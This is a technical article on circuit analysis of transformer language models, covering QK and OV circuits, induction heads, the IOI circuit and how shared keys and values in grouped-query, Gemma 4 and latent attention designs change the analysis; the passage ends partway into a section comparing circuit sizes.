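# Circuit analysis of modern transformer variants

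## The original framework and what it assumed about the model

Circuit analysis tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the parts responsible for it and working out, from the weights, what each part computes. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers trained networks. Most of its vocabulary for language models comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The paper rewrites the transformer, the network design behind nearly every current language model, as a sum of pieces that can be studied separately, without changing what the network computes. How fully a transformer can be rewritten this way depends on details of its design, many of which have changed since 2021.

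### A transformer as a running sum

A language model predicts the next token, a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the 2021 models). The model first looks up each input token in an embedding matrix $W_E$, which has a column of $d$ numbers for every vocabulary entry. That column is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector the model keeps for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. The width $d$ is in the hundreds in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

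Each layer then makes two additions. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) comes next and works on each position separately. With $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$, $h$ for a head and $m$ for the MLP:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + m(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

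The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, passes every resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function $g$, and multiplies by another matrix. Each number that comes out of $g$ belongs to a neuron, and a standard MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the same computation neuron by neuron:

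$$m(x) = \sum_u g(w_u^{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_u^{\text{out}}$$

So a neuron compares the stream with one vector, its reading direction, and adds some multiple of another vector back.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into one score per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum and $W_U$ is linear, the logits are also a sum, with one term for each head, each neuron and the original embedding. Multiplying a component's output by $W_U$ gives its contribution to the score of every candidate next word.

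Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing, and all communication between layers passes through it. If one layer writes with a matrix $W_O^1$ and a later layer reads with $W_I^2$, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ measures how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. The channel is also crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

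Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their main algebra. Real transformers apply it before every read from the residual stream, recentring the stream vector and dividing it by its own standard deviation. The recentring is a fixed linear map that can be folded into the next weight matrix, whereas the division varies with the input. They treat the division as a variable weight on all the paths through that layer, which preserves the algebra but makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

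### From a head to its QK and OV circuits

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them shrink the stream vector from $d$ dimensions to a much smaller $d_{\text{head}}$ (usually 64 in the 2021 models), producing a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ at each position. The remaining matrix, $W_O$, maps back up to $d$ dimensions. The head then computes

$$A_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O\, r_i$$

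For a given $i$, the numbers $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. They form the attention pattern, the weights with which position $i$ draws on each position $j$. Now put the definitions of query, key and value back in:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j, \qquad q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T\,(W_Q^T W_K)\, x_j$$

The framework describes an attention head with two $d \times d$ matrices, without explicit queries, keys and values. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, scores how strongly one position attends to another. The OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position.

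$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ have rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, which might be 64 in a model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each head therefore reads from and writes to small subspaces of the stream. Its behavior depends only on these two products, not on the four original matrices individually. For example, multiplying $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by the same rotation leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged, so the head behaves exactly as before.

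Elhage and colleagues justify studying the QK and OV circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In the frozen run, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the input tokens (layer normalisation aside). All the nonlinearity is in the patterns, which come from the QK circuit alone.

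### Expanding a one-layer model into its paths

Take a model with one attention layer and no MLP, and write $t_j$ for the vector that has a one in the slot for token $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The stream entering the heads is $x_j = W_E t_j$, so the logits at position $i$ are

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\; t_j$$

This is path expansion: the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each route from input to output. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, give the compact form

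$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W^h_{OV} W_E)$$

where the factor to the left of $\otimes$ acts across positions and the factor to the right acts on the vector at each position.

The term $W_U W_E$ is the direct path. It moves no information between positions, so it can only represent which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term belongs to a single head, and each head is described by two tables with the whole vocabulary along both sides. The first, $W_E^T W^h_{QK} W_E$, gives how strongly the current token attends to each possible earlier token. The second, $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$, gives how much an attended token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

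Read together, the tables give what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C". For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the probability of "nes", the next part of "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament. Most heads in these small models copy, meaning that they raise the probability of whatever token they attend to. By a test on the eigenvalues of the OV table, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did so. Splitting the pattern across two tables also forces errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table pairs the source token with the current token, the other pairs it with the next token, and neither holds all three.

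This may not amount to full understanding. The algorithm is known, but a single expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to what one gets from looking at the weights of a giant linear regression.

### What a second layer adds

With two attention layers, heads can compose, meaning that a later head's queries, keys or values use what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. When heads compose through the values, the expansion gains terms containing $W^{2}_{OV} W^{1}_{OV}$ and the product of the two attention patterns, $A^2 A^1$. Such a pair acts like one extra head, called a "virtual attention head".

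Composition through keys or queries does something else: it changes where the later head attends. Writing out only the key side, the second-layer score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$x_i^T\, W_{QK} \Big( x_j + \sum_h \sum_{l \le j} A^h_{jl}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_l \Big)$$

so whether $i$ attends to $j$ can now depend on some other token $l$ that a first-layer head brought to $j$. One can measure the strength of the link from the weights alone, as the norm of $W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}$ divided by the norms of the two matrices, less the value one would expect from random matrices.

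In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, attention heads composed mainly through keys. To test the virtual heads, they reran the model with frozen attention patterns and removed every path through two heads in succession, and the loss changed little. They later corrected a bug in their chart of composition between heads. The corrected chart keeps the main link and adds some weaker ones.

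The exact results are limited to attention-only models of at most two layers. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the expansion cannot be extended through them, because a matrix distributes over a sum of head outputs but not through the function $g$. Elhage and colleagues called the missing MLPs a major weakness of their work, but they also reported that large models contain many induction heads built the same way as those in the toy models. This evidence covers some parts of a large model and falls far short of a full account of one.

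### Induction heads, GPT-2 small and the IOI circuit

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. The head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of that token (copying). The mechanism requires two heads. At each position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer writes information about the token just before it. The induction head's keys read that information, so the key at position $j$ encodes token $j-1$; in the formula above, $l = j-1$. When the query encodes the current token, it matches the key at the position the head should copy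 from. A one-layer attention-only model has no earlier head, so it cannot do this in general. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations to test whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, the fall in a model's prediction error as the context gets longer. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for large models.

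After 2021, researchers doing detailed circuit analysis needed a real language model that was still small, and GPT-2 small became the standard test case. It is the smallest of the GPT-2 models, which OpenAI released in 2019, and has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an ordinary MLP.

The best-known result on GPT-2 small concerns indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked backwards from the logits to find a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence and write it into the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy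 it to the output. Induction heads and previous-token heads detect the repetition by another route, backup name movers take over only if the regular ones are removed, and negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. The circuit alone reproduces 87% of the full model's margin for "Mary" over "John". However, it fails the hardest completeness test, which searches for sets of heads that make the circuit and the model differ when removed from both. For some sets, the difference was as much as 87% of the original margin. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs intact, and the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first layer.

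Later work uses four tools over and over.

- Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what depends on it. Wang and colleagues used averages, because zeros gave noisy results.
- Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes. Path patching does this only along chosen routes, which separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.
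- A sparse autoencoder is a trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, a feature being a direction in activation space that stands for one recognisable property of the input.
- A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP layer, which approximates the layer's output through a few active features.

### Eight assumptions

The derivations above, and the habits of work that grew up around GPT-2 small, rest on eight properties of the model.

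1. Outputs simply add in the residual stream. Without this there is no path expansion at all. Layer normalisation already strains it in GPT-2 small. Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models, normalises on the way out of a layer as well as on the way in, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), so the size of one head's contribution depends on what the other heads in its layer produced.
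2. Each head has its own keys and values. This is what makes $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ the private property of a head. Many newer models have a group of query heads use a single KV head, and the global layers of the larger Gemma 4 models go further and reuse the keys as the values.
3. The MLP reads what attention has just written. In the equations above $m$ takes $x^{\text{mid}}$ as its input, which gives every head a path into the MLP of its own layer. That path disappears in a parallel block, where attention and MLP read the same input and the model adds both outputs together.
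4. A neuron has one reading direction. The function $g$ receives a single number, $w_u^{\text{in}} \cdot x$, and one vector tells the analyst what the neuron responds to. Neurons in a gated MLP multiply two different linear readings of the input.
5. The same weights process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model they do not, because a router picks a few MLPs, the experts, for each token. The Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters uses 8 of 128 experts per token plus one that all tokens share. Which matrices belong in a path then depends on the text.
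6. The attention score is a fixed bilinear form, a matrix sandwiched between two vectors: $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$. Elhage and colleagues kept to this in their own models by adding position vectors to the inputs of the queries and keys. Rotary positions put a different rotation into the middle of the sandwich for each distance between tokens, and some models also rescale the queries and keys.
7. Every layer can see every earlier token. The sums over $j \le i$ say so, and the 2021 models did attend over their whole context of 2,048 tokens. Local layers attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens.
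8. There are few enough heads to inspect one by one. GPT-2 small has 144, which makes 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head that might compose. Gemma 4 31B has 1,920 heads and about 1.8 million such pairs.

In the table below, only GPT-2 small has all eight properties, and it has property 1 only up to normalisation. The table includes one model size from each family. Pythia is a research suite from the non-profit EleutherAI, Llama 3 is Meta's, Qwen3 is Alibaba's, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka counts 50 local layers with a window of 1,024 tokens and 10 global layers in Gemma 4 31B, which accepts up to 256,000 tokens. "Normalised" in the table means that the model rescales queries and keys before comparing them, and a soft cap is a smooth limit on the size of the attention score.

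| Model | Layers × heads | Width | KV heads per layer | MLP reads attention's output | MLP | Attention score | Local layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 = 144 | 768 | 12 | yes | plain | plain | none |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 4,096 | 32 | no (parallel) | plain | rotary on a quarter of dimensions | none |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 4,096 | 8 | yes | gated | rotary | none |
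| Gemma 2 9B | 42 × 16 = 672 | 3,584 | 8 | yes | gated | rotary, soft cap | 21 of 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 × 32 = 1,984 | 5,376 | 16 | yes | gated | rotary, normalised | 52 of 62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 × 32 = 1,920 | 5,376 | 16 local, 4 global | yes | gated | rotary (partial in global layers), normalised | 50 of 60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 × 32 = 1,152 | 4,096 | 8 | yes | gated | rotary, normalised | none |
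| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 × 16 = 256 | 2,048 | 16 | yes | gated, 8 of 64 experts | rotary, normalised | none |

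## Query-key and output-value circuits when heads share keys and values

The second assumption on the list is that every head has its own keys and values. It is false for five of the eight models in the table (Llama 3, Qwen3 and the three Gemma models). In these models, each query head has its own query and output weights but shares the key and value weights of a KV head with other query heads.

Heads share keys and values to speed up generation. A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token attends to the earlier ones, so the computer keeps the earlier keys and values in memory (the KV cache) and reads them all back at every step. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, calculated that this reading, rather than the arithmetic, limits generation speed on modern hardware. The paper proposes multi-query attention, in which all the heads of a layer use a single KV head.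 On a six-layer translation model with eight heads, this cut the time per generated token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while the BLEU score for translation quality fell from 26.7 to 26.5. A model with the same number of parameters but only one head of the same size, and therefore the same amount of cache, scored 25.8. So in this small model, most of the benefit of eight heads over one comes from their separate queries and outputs, which multi-query attention keeps.

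One KV head per layer proved too few for large models. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention, which splits the query heads into groups and gives each group one KV head. It is the same as multi-query attention when there is one group, and the same as standard attention when each query head has its own group. They converted Google's T5 XXL model by averaging the key matrices and the value matrices within each group, then trained it for another 5% of its original steps. With eight groups, the model averaged 47.1 across their tasks, against 47.2 for the original and 46.6 for a single group, and ran more than five times as fast as the original. Grouped-query attention is now close to universal in open models, according to Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*.

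### The circuits of one head in a group

Write $g(h)$ for the group of query head $h$. Neighbouring heads form a group, so if 32 query heads share 16 KV heads, heads 1 and 2 use KV head 1, heads 3 and 4 use KV head 2, and so on. The queries still carry the head's own index, while the keys and values carry only the group's:

$$q_i^h = W_Q^h x_i, \qquad k_j^{g(h)} = W_K^{g(h)} x_j, \qquad v_j^{g(h)} = W_V^{g(h)} x_j$$

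Putting these into the head's output gives the two circuits as before:

$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^T\, W_K^{g(h)}, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h\, W_V^{g(h)}$$

The rest of the derivation is unchanged. The path expansion of a one-layer model is still an exact sum with one term per query head, and each head's output table is $W_U W_O^h W_V^{g(h)} W_E$.

Two heads $a$ and $b$ in the same group can behave differently. At position $i$ both compare their queries with the same keys $k_1, k_2, \dots, k_i$, but $q_i^a$ may line up with $k_3$ and $q_i^b$ with $k_7$, so each head has its own attention pattern. Even when both attend to the same position $j$, one adds $W_O^a v_j$ to the residual stream and the other adds $W_O^b v_j$, and these vectors can be unrelated. For example, one head might copy a name while the other uses the same value to lower the score of a different word.

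Heads in the same group share the right-hand factor of both products. $W_{QK}^a$ and $W_{QK}^b$ both end in $W_K^g$, so any direction of $x_j$ that $W_K^g$ maps to zero has no effect on where either head attends. Likewise, any direction that $W_V^g$ maps to zero has no effect on what either head copies. This is easy to confirm in a trained model by stacking the OV matrices of two heads vertically. With 256-dimensional values, the result can have rank 512 for two ordinary heads but at most 256 for two heads in the same group.

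Composition feels the difference on the key and value sides. Suppose an earlier component adds a vector $u$ to the stream at position $j$. The group's key at $j$ changes by $W_K^g u$, and the attention score of every head $h$ in the group changes by

$$\frac{q_i^h \cdot W_K^g u}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The heads in a group share the same change to the key, $W_K^g u$, but its effect on each head's attention score depends on that head's query. The score stays the same only if the query is orthogonal to $W_K^g u$. For example, an induction head needs keys that carry the identity of the previous token, so every other head in its group also gets keys containing that information, whether or not it uses it. If $W_K^g$ does not pick up what the previous-token head writes, no head in the group can use that output to become an induction head.

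Each head still has its own $W_Q^h$, so composition through the queries remains specific to that head. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers through their queries, so grouping would not change that link.

Sharing values probably harms a model more than sharing keys. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a layer's key matrices come to read similar parts of the residual stream as training goes on, while its value matrices keep reading nearly orthogonal parts. In the same paper, discarding half of the key heads of Llama 3.1 8B and rebuilding their outputs with linear maps lowered accuracy on a benchmark of school mathematics problems by 1.97 percentage points. Doing the same to the values lowered it by 4.30 points, and doing it to both lowered it by 6.73. The model was compressed after training and already shares its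 KV heads, so this is only indirect evidence about what grouping does during training.

### How much of the stream Gemma 4 31B can read

Bainsla (2026) reports in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* that Gemma 4 31B has 16 KV heads of 256 dimensions in each local layer and 4 of 512 dimensions in each global layer. Every layer has 32 query heads, so two share each KV head in a local layer and eight share each one in a global layer.

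A value matrix with 256 rows can read at most 256 dimensions of the residual stream. Summed over KV heads, the values can read at most $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ dimensions in a local layer and $4 \times 512 = 2{,}048$ in a global one. If every query head had its own values, these limits would be 8,192 and 16,384, both above the stream's 5,376 dimensions, so the values could read all of it.

| Layer | Width | Query heads per KV head | KV heads × size | Dimensions the values can read | Share of width |
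|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1 | 12 × 64 | 768 | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 4 | 8 × 128 | 1,024 | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B, local | 5,376 | 2 | 16 × 256 | 4,096 | 76% |
| Gemma 4 31B, global | 5,376 | 8 | 4 × 512 | 2,048 | 38% |

In GPT-2 small, an attention layer could in principle move anything in the stream from one position to another. In a global layer of Gemma 4 31B, at least 3,328 dimensions of the stream at each earlier position stay where they are. An analyst can find them from the weights alone, as the directions that all four value matrices map to zero. If the information a later head supposedly copies lies in those directions, the head cannot be copying it, so an analyst can rule out the proposed circuit with little computation.

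The limit applies only to reading. Each query head keeps its own $W_O^h$, so the 32 heads together can write to every dimension of the residual stream, even though they read from the same 2,048.

### Which coordinates are arbitrary

Without rotary positions, one can multiply a head's keys by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the queries. The rotation that leaves a standard head unchanged is a special case. *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* (Karbevski and Mijoski, 2026) counts this freedom as one invertible matrix per head. The values and the output matrix can be changed separately in the same way. Because these changes leave the QK and OV products the same, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses those products as the standard description of a head when comparing two trained networks.

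Within a group, the matrices have to serve everybody. Let $S$ change the coordinates of the group's keys and $T$ those of its values. The function stays the same if, for every query head $h$ in the group,

$$W_K^g \to S\,W_K^g, \quad W_Q^h \to S^{-T}\,W_Q^h, \qquad W_V^g \to T\,W_V^g, \quad W_O^h \to W_O^h\,T^{-1}$$

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) proved in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that there is no other freedom near a given set of weights, as long as the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same QK product. The second condition is needed because, if two heads have identical attention patterns, part of one head's OV matrix can be moved to the other's without changing their sum, which would add a freedom unrelated to the choice of coordinates.

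Their formula has no rotary positions, which greatly restrict the choice of $S$. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) finds that $S$ must commute with the rotation. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that trading scale between values and outputs works regardless of how the model encodes position. The same argument covers a general $T$, since the rotation never touches the values. Llama 3 8B has eight KV heads of size 128 in each layer, so the choice of $T$ leaves $8 \times 128^2 = 131{,}072$ arbitrary numbers per layer. If each of the 32 query heads had its own value space, there would be $32 \times 128^2 = 524{,}288$.

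This has a practical benefit for anyone comparing heads by their mixed values, the attention-weighted sums $r_i^h$ that go into the output matrix. For two heads in GPT-2 small, $r_i^a$ and $r_i^b$ live in unrelated coordinates, and comparing them number by number is meaningless. For two heads in a group they are weighted averages of the same vectors, so one can simply subtract:

$$r_i^a - r_i^b = \sum_{j \le i} \left(A_{ij}^a - A_{ij}^b\right) v_j^g$$

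If the difference is zero, both heads have retrieved the same content, possibly from different positions. Copying $r_i^a$ into head $b$ shows what $b$ would have written with that content. A sparse autoencoder trained on the values of a KV head gives features that apply to every query head sharing that KV head, and multiplying a feature by each $W_O^h$ shows how each head writes it to the residual stream.

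The cosine similarity between two value vectors depends partly on the coordinates training happened to reach. A shared rotation preserves it, but $T$ may also stretch some directions more than others, which changes the cosine. Equality, differences and linear combinations do not have this problem. Comparisons between groups still need the full products. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026), for example, measures how much heads differ using the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

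Ainslie and colleagues convert a trained model by averaging key matrices from different heads, which looks odd because each head's coordinates are arbitrary and need not match another's. Rotating one head's keys and queries beforehand would leave the original model unchanged but change the average. Yet the grouped model gave reasonable results before any further training, and averaging beat both keeping one head's weights and starting from random ones. Their explanation is an intuition that averaging preserves the most information from the trained model. Perhaps training leaves the heads in more similar coordinates than the algebra requires.

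### Ablating a query head or a KV head

In GPT-2 small, "ablate head 5" is nearly unambiguous. In a grouped model it can mean two interventions with different results.

Ablating a query head changes one term of the layer's sum, $W_O^h r_i^h$, and leaves the terms of the other heads in its group unchanged. Ablating a KV head replaces the group's keys or values, which changes two terms at once in a local layer of Gemma 4 31B, four in Llama 3 8B, and eight in a global layer of Gemma 4 31B.

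Replacing a KV head's keys also has a different effect from replacing its values. Replacing the values with the same average vector $\bar v$ at every position makes each head in the group write the constant $W_O^h \bar v$, because its attention weights sum to one. Replacing the keys with the same vector at every position makes all scores for a given query equal, if we ignore rotary position embeddings. The heads then still write information from the values, but only as an even average, because they can no longer select which positions to attend to.

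A large effect from ablating a KV head shows that the task depends on something in the group, but not whether it depends on one query head or all of them. Ablating the query heads one at a time can miss an effect that appears only when two are ablated together, so both experiments are worth running. A published circuit should state whether its "heads" are KV heads or query heads. Otherwise a count of heads in Llama cannot be compared with the 26 in the IOI circuit.

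Analysis software can hide the fact that query heads share keys and values. TransformerLens is an open-source library for reading and overwriting a model's activations. Its code for grouped attention, reproduced in *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026), stores one key matrix and one value matrix per KV head. When a user requests the key weights `W_K`, the library repeats each key matrix once for every query head in the group. Code written for GPT-2 then runs without changes and computes correct QK and OV products, but the shape of the result doesn't show that several of the matrices are copies.

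By default, the key and value activation hooks have one entry per KV head, while the mixed values have one entry per query head. In Llama 3 8B, with heads numbered from zero, entry 5 at the key hook serves query heads 20 to 23, but query head 5 belongs to KV head 1. Patching "head 5" in both the keys and the mixed values therefore intervenes on two unrelated parts of the model.

A setting called `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` makes the library compute a separate copy of the keys and values for every query head. The output stays the same unless someone edits a copy. Path patching needs these separate copies. To test whether an early previous-token head affects head 20 through its keys, one edits head 20's copy and leaves the copies for heads 21, 22 and 23 unchanged. Changing the residual stream at a single position could not produce this state, because all four heads would receive the new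 key. The experiment isolates one route through the model, much as freezing the attention patterns does, so it does not predict what happens when the residual stream itself changes.

### Gemma's global layers: one projection for keys and values

The global layers of Gemma 4 31B have no value matrix at all. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gemma.gemma4_bridge*, a converter between model formats, has to make special allowance for its absence. Bainsla sets out the computation. The layer projects the stream once, rescales the result to a fixed size, uses that as the value, and derives the key from the value:

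$$y_j = W_K^g x_j, \qquad v_j = \frac{y_j}{\text{rms}(y_j)}, \qquad k_j = R_j\,(w \odot v_j)$$

Here $\text{rms}$ is the root mean square of the 512 entries, $w$ is a fixed vector of learned weights that multiplies the entries one by one, and $R_j$ is a position-dependent rotation that changes only 128 of the 512 dimensions. The 12B and 26B models do the same, while the small E2B and E4B models use separate values.

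On the 384 unrotated dimensions, moving $w$ to the query leaves the score unchanged, and the query is then scored directly against the vector that the head copies. Where a head attends and what it copies come from the same weights. The OV circuit becomes $W_O^h W_K^g$ multiplied by a number that depends on the source position. One can treat that number as a variable weight on the path, like the division in layer normalisation.

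A head that uses the same projection for keys and values can still match on one property and copy another, provided the projection has room for both. For example, an induction head attends to position $j$ based on the token before $j$ and copies the token at $j$, so the shared projection $y_j$ must encode both tokens. The query aligns with the part of $y_j$ that encodes the previous token, and $W_O^h$ passes on only the part that encodes the token at $j$. $W_Q^h$ and $W_O^h$ must do all of this separation because they are the only matrices still specific to the head. All eight query heads in the group use the same 512-dimensional $y_j$, so it must encode the information each of them needs.

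Query, key and value composition therefore all remain possible, but key and value composition are no longer independent. A vector $u$ added at position $j$ enters both the key and the value or neither. It can change the value without changing the attention score only if the query has no component along the direction that $u$ adds to the key, and even then the rescaling by $\text{rms}(y_j)$ slightly changes everything else. An experimenter can still overwrite $k_j$ or $v_j$ alone, which is useful for finding out which of the two a head depends on.

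The rescaling also gives every value the same length, $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$. In an ordinary head, a position with nothing relevant in it can produce a value close to zero. With rescaling, a position contributes little only if it receives little attention or if $W_O^h$ suppresses its value.

### Gemma's small models: late layers with borrowed keys and values

E2B and E4B save memory by sharing keys and values across layers. Google DeepMind reports that 20 of the 35 layers in E2B and 18 of the 42 in E4B share them. The last layers have no key or value matrix and use the keys and values of an earlier layer. According to the reading notes *Gemma 4*, by jianyuh, each takes them from the nearest earlier layer of the same type (local or global) that computes its own.

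In E2B, every fifth layer is global, and only layers 1 to 15 compute their own keys and values. The last local layer among these is 14 and the last global layer is 15, so all later local layers use the keys and values of layer 14, and the later global layers (20, 25, 30 and 35) use those of layer 15.

For a head $h$ in late layer $L$ whose source is layer $s$, the output is

$$h(x)_i = W_O^{L,h} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{L,h}\; W_V^{s}\, x_j^{(s)}, \qquad A_{ij}^{L,h} \text{ from } \left(W_Q^{L,h} x_i^{(L)}\right) \cdot \left(W_K^{s}\, x_j^{(s)}\right)$$

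with $x^{(s)}$ for the stream as it enters layer $s$ (the group index is left out for readability). The query is current. The keys and values date from layer $s$, and nothing that layers $s$ to $L-1$ write can get into them.

Query composition works between any two layers, as in other models. Key and value composition works only with components from before the source layer. Of the 595 pairs of an earlier and a later layer in E2B, 369 can compose through keys or values. Two late heads cannot form a virtual attention head, because the later head's values are computed at the source layer, before the earlier head runs. A late induction head is still possible, even in the last layer, but its previous-token head must be in the first 13 layers if the induction head is local, or in the first 14 if it is global.

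As a result, E2B's layers from 16 on can change what the current token looks for among the stored keys, but whatever a position computes in those layers stays at that position. This simplifies circuit analysis. For example, patching the residual stream at an earlier position just before layer 20 cannot change the prediction at the end of the text, so researchers don't need to run that experiment.

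The drawback of sharing KV heads across layers is that one intervention affects many more query heads. A Hugging Face configuration file for a model with the same layer counts as E2B lists eight query heads and one KV head per layer. At those settings, layer 14 and the 16 local layers that reuse its keys and values have 136 query heads sharing one KV head. Ablating that KV head is closer to ablating half the model's attention than to ablating one head. However, the mixed values of all 136 heads are in the same coordinates, so the direct comparisons that work within a group also work across these 17 layers.

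### Latent attention

Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek uses in its V2, V3 and R1 models, puts the sharing in a different place. The layer first compresses the stream at each position into a short vector, the latent, and every head then builds its own keys and values from it. Leaving aside a normalisation of the latent and a separate part of the key that carries position,

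$$c_j = W_D\, x_j, \qquad k_j^h = W_{UK}^h\, c_j, \qquad v_j^h = W_{UV}^h\, c_j$$

The two circuits are then

$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^T\, W_{UK}^h\, W_D, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h\, W_{UV}^h\, W_D$$

In multi-head latent attention, unlike in variants where heads share keys and values, each head has its own key and value weights. Each head can therefore rotate its own coordinates, as a standard head can, so the value vectors of two heads are not comparable. The heads share the latent instead.

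All three kinds of composition remain possible here, but key and value composition must pass through $W_D$, which the whole layer shares. DeepSeek-V3 has a residual stream of 7,168 dimensions, 128 heads and a latent of 512 dimensions, so the values of all 128 heads together read at most 7% of the stream, compared with 38% in a Gemma global layer. An earlier component can write entirely in directions that $W_D$ does not read, and then no head in the layer can copy its output. Each head applies its own weights to whatever $W_D$ does read, so it can use or discard that information separately for attention and for copying, which Gemma's global layers do not allow.

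The position part of the key bypasses the latent and comes directly from the residual stream, so an earlier component can influence attention through it without affecting what the heads copy.

Standard tools fit latent attention badly. TransformerLens normally lets a researcher edit the input to one head's queries, keys or values separately. According to its documentation of the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*, these hooks do not exist for latent attention, because keys and values enter through a joint projection and queries are compressed separately. A researcher can instead edit the latent, which affects every head's keys and values at once, or edit a single head's keys and values after the head computes them.

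### The verdict on private keys and values

Assumption 2 is false for most current models, but we can still define QK and OV circuits. In every design covered here, from grouped heads to latent attention, each query head has an attention pattern and an output that we can write as products of weight matrices, sometimes with input-dependent scaling. Path expansion still works, and it has fewer terms for the small Gemma models.

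When heads share keys and values, researchers can no longer treat a head as the smallest unit on the receiving side. In GPT-2 small, a researcher could write that one head gets its keys from another. In Llama 3 8B, four query heads read from each KV head, so the same claim is about the KV head, and researchers need an ungrouped path-patching experiment to show which of the four query heads matters. Gemma's global layers are the most serious case because their weights no longer separate where a head looks from what it copies. That separation was the main attraction of the QK and OV split, and researchers now have to recover it from the queries and the output weights, or by overwriting keys and values one at a time.

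## Whether sharing keys and values makes circuits smaller

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that models with shared keys and values have smaller and more stable circuits than models without them. Most large open models share keys and values, so if this is right, they are easier to analyze than their size suggests. However, this prominent claim about circuit size depends on how one counts components. When one KV head serves six query heads, ablating it can count as removing one component or six.

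### The comparison

Venkatesh compares three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, in which query heads share them. Each model does three tasks:

- IOI, on 500 sentences.
- Induction, on 200 sequences of random tokens that end with a repeat of an earlier token.
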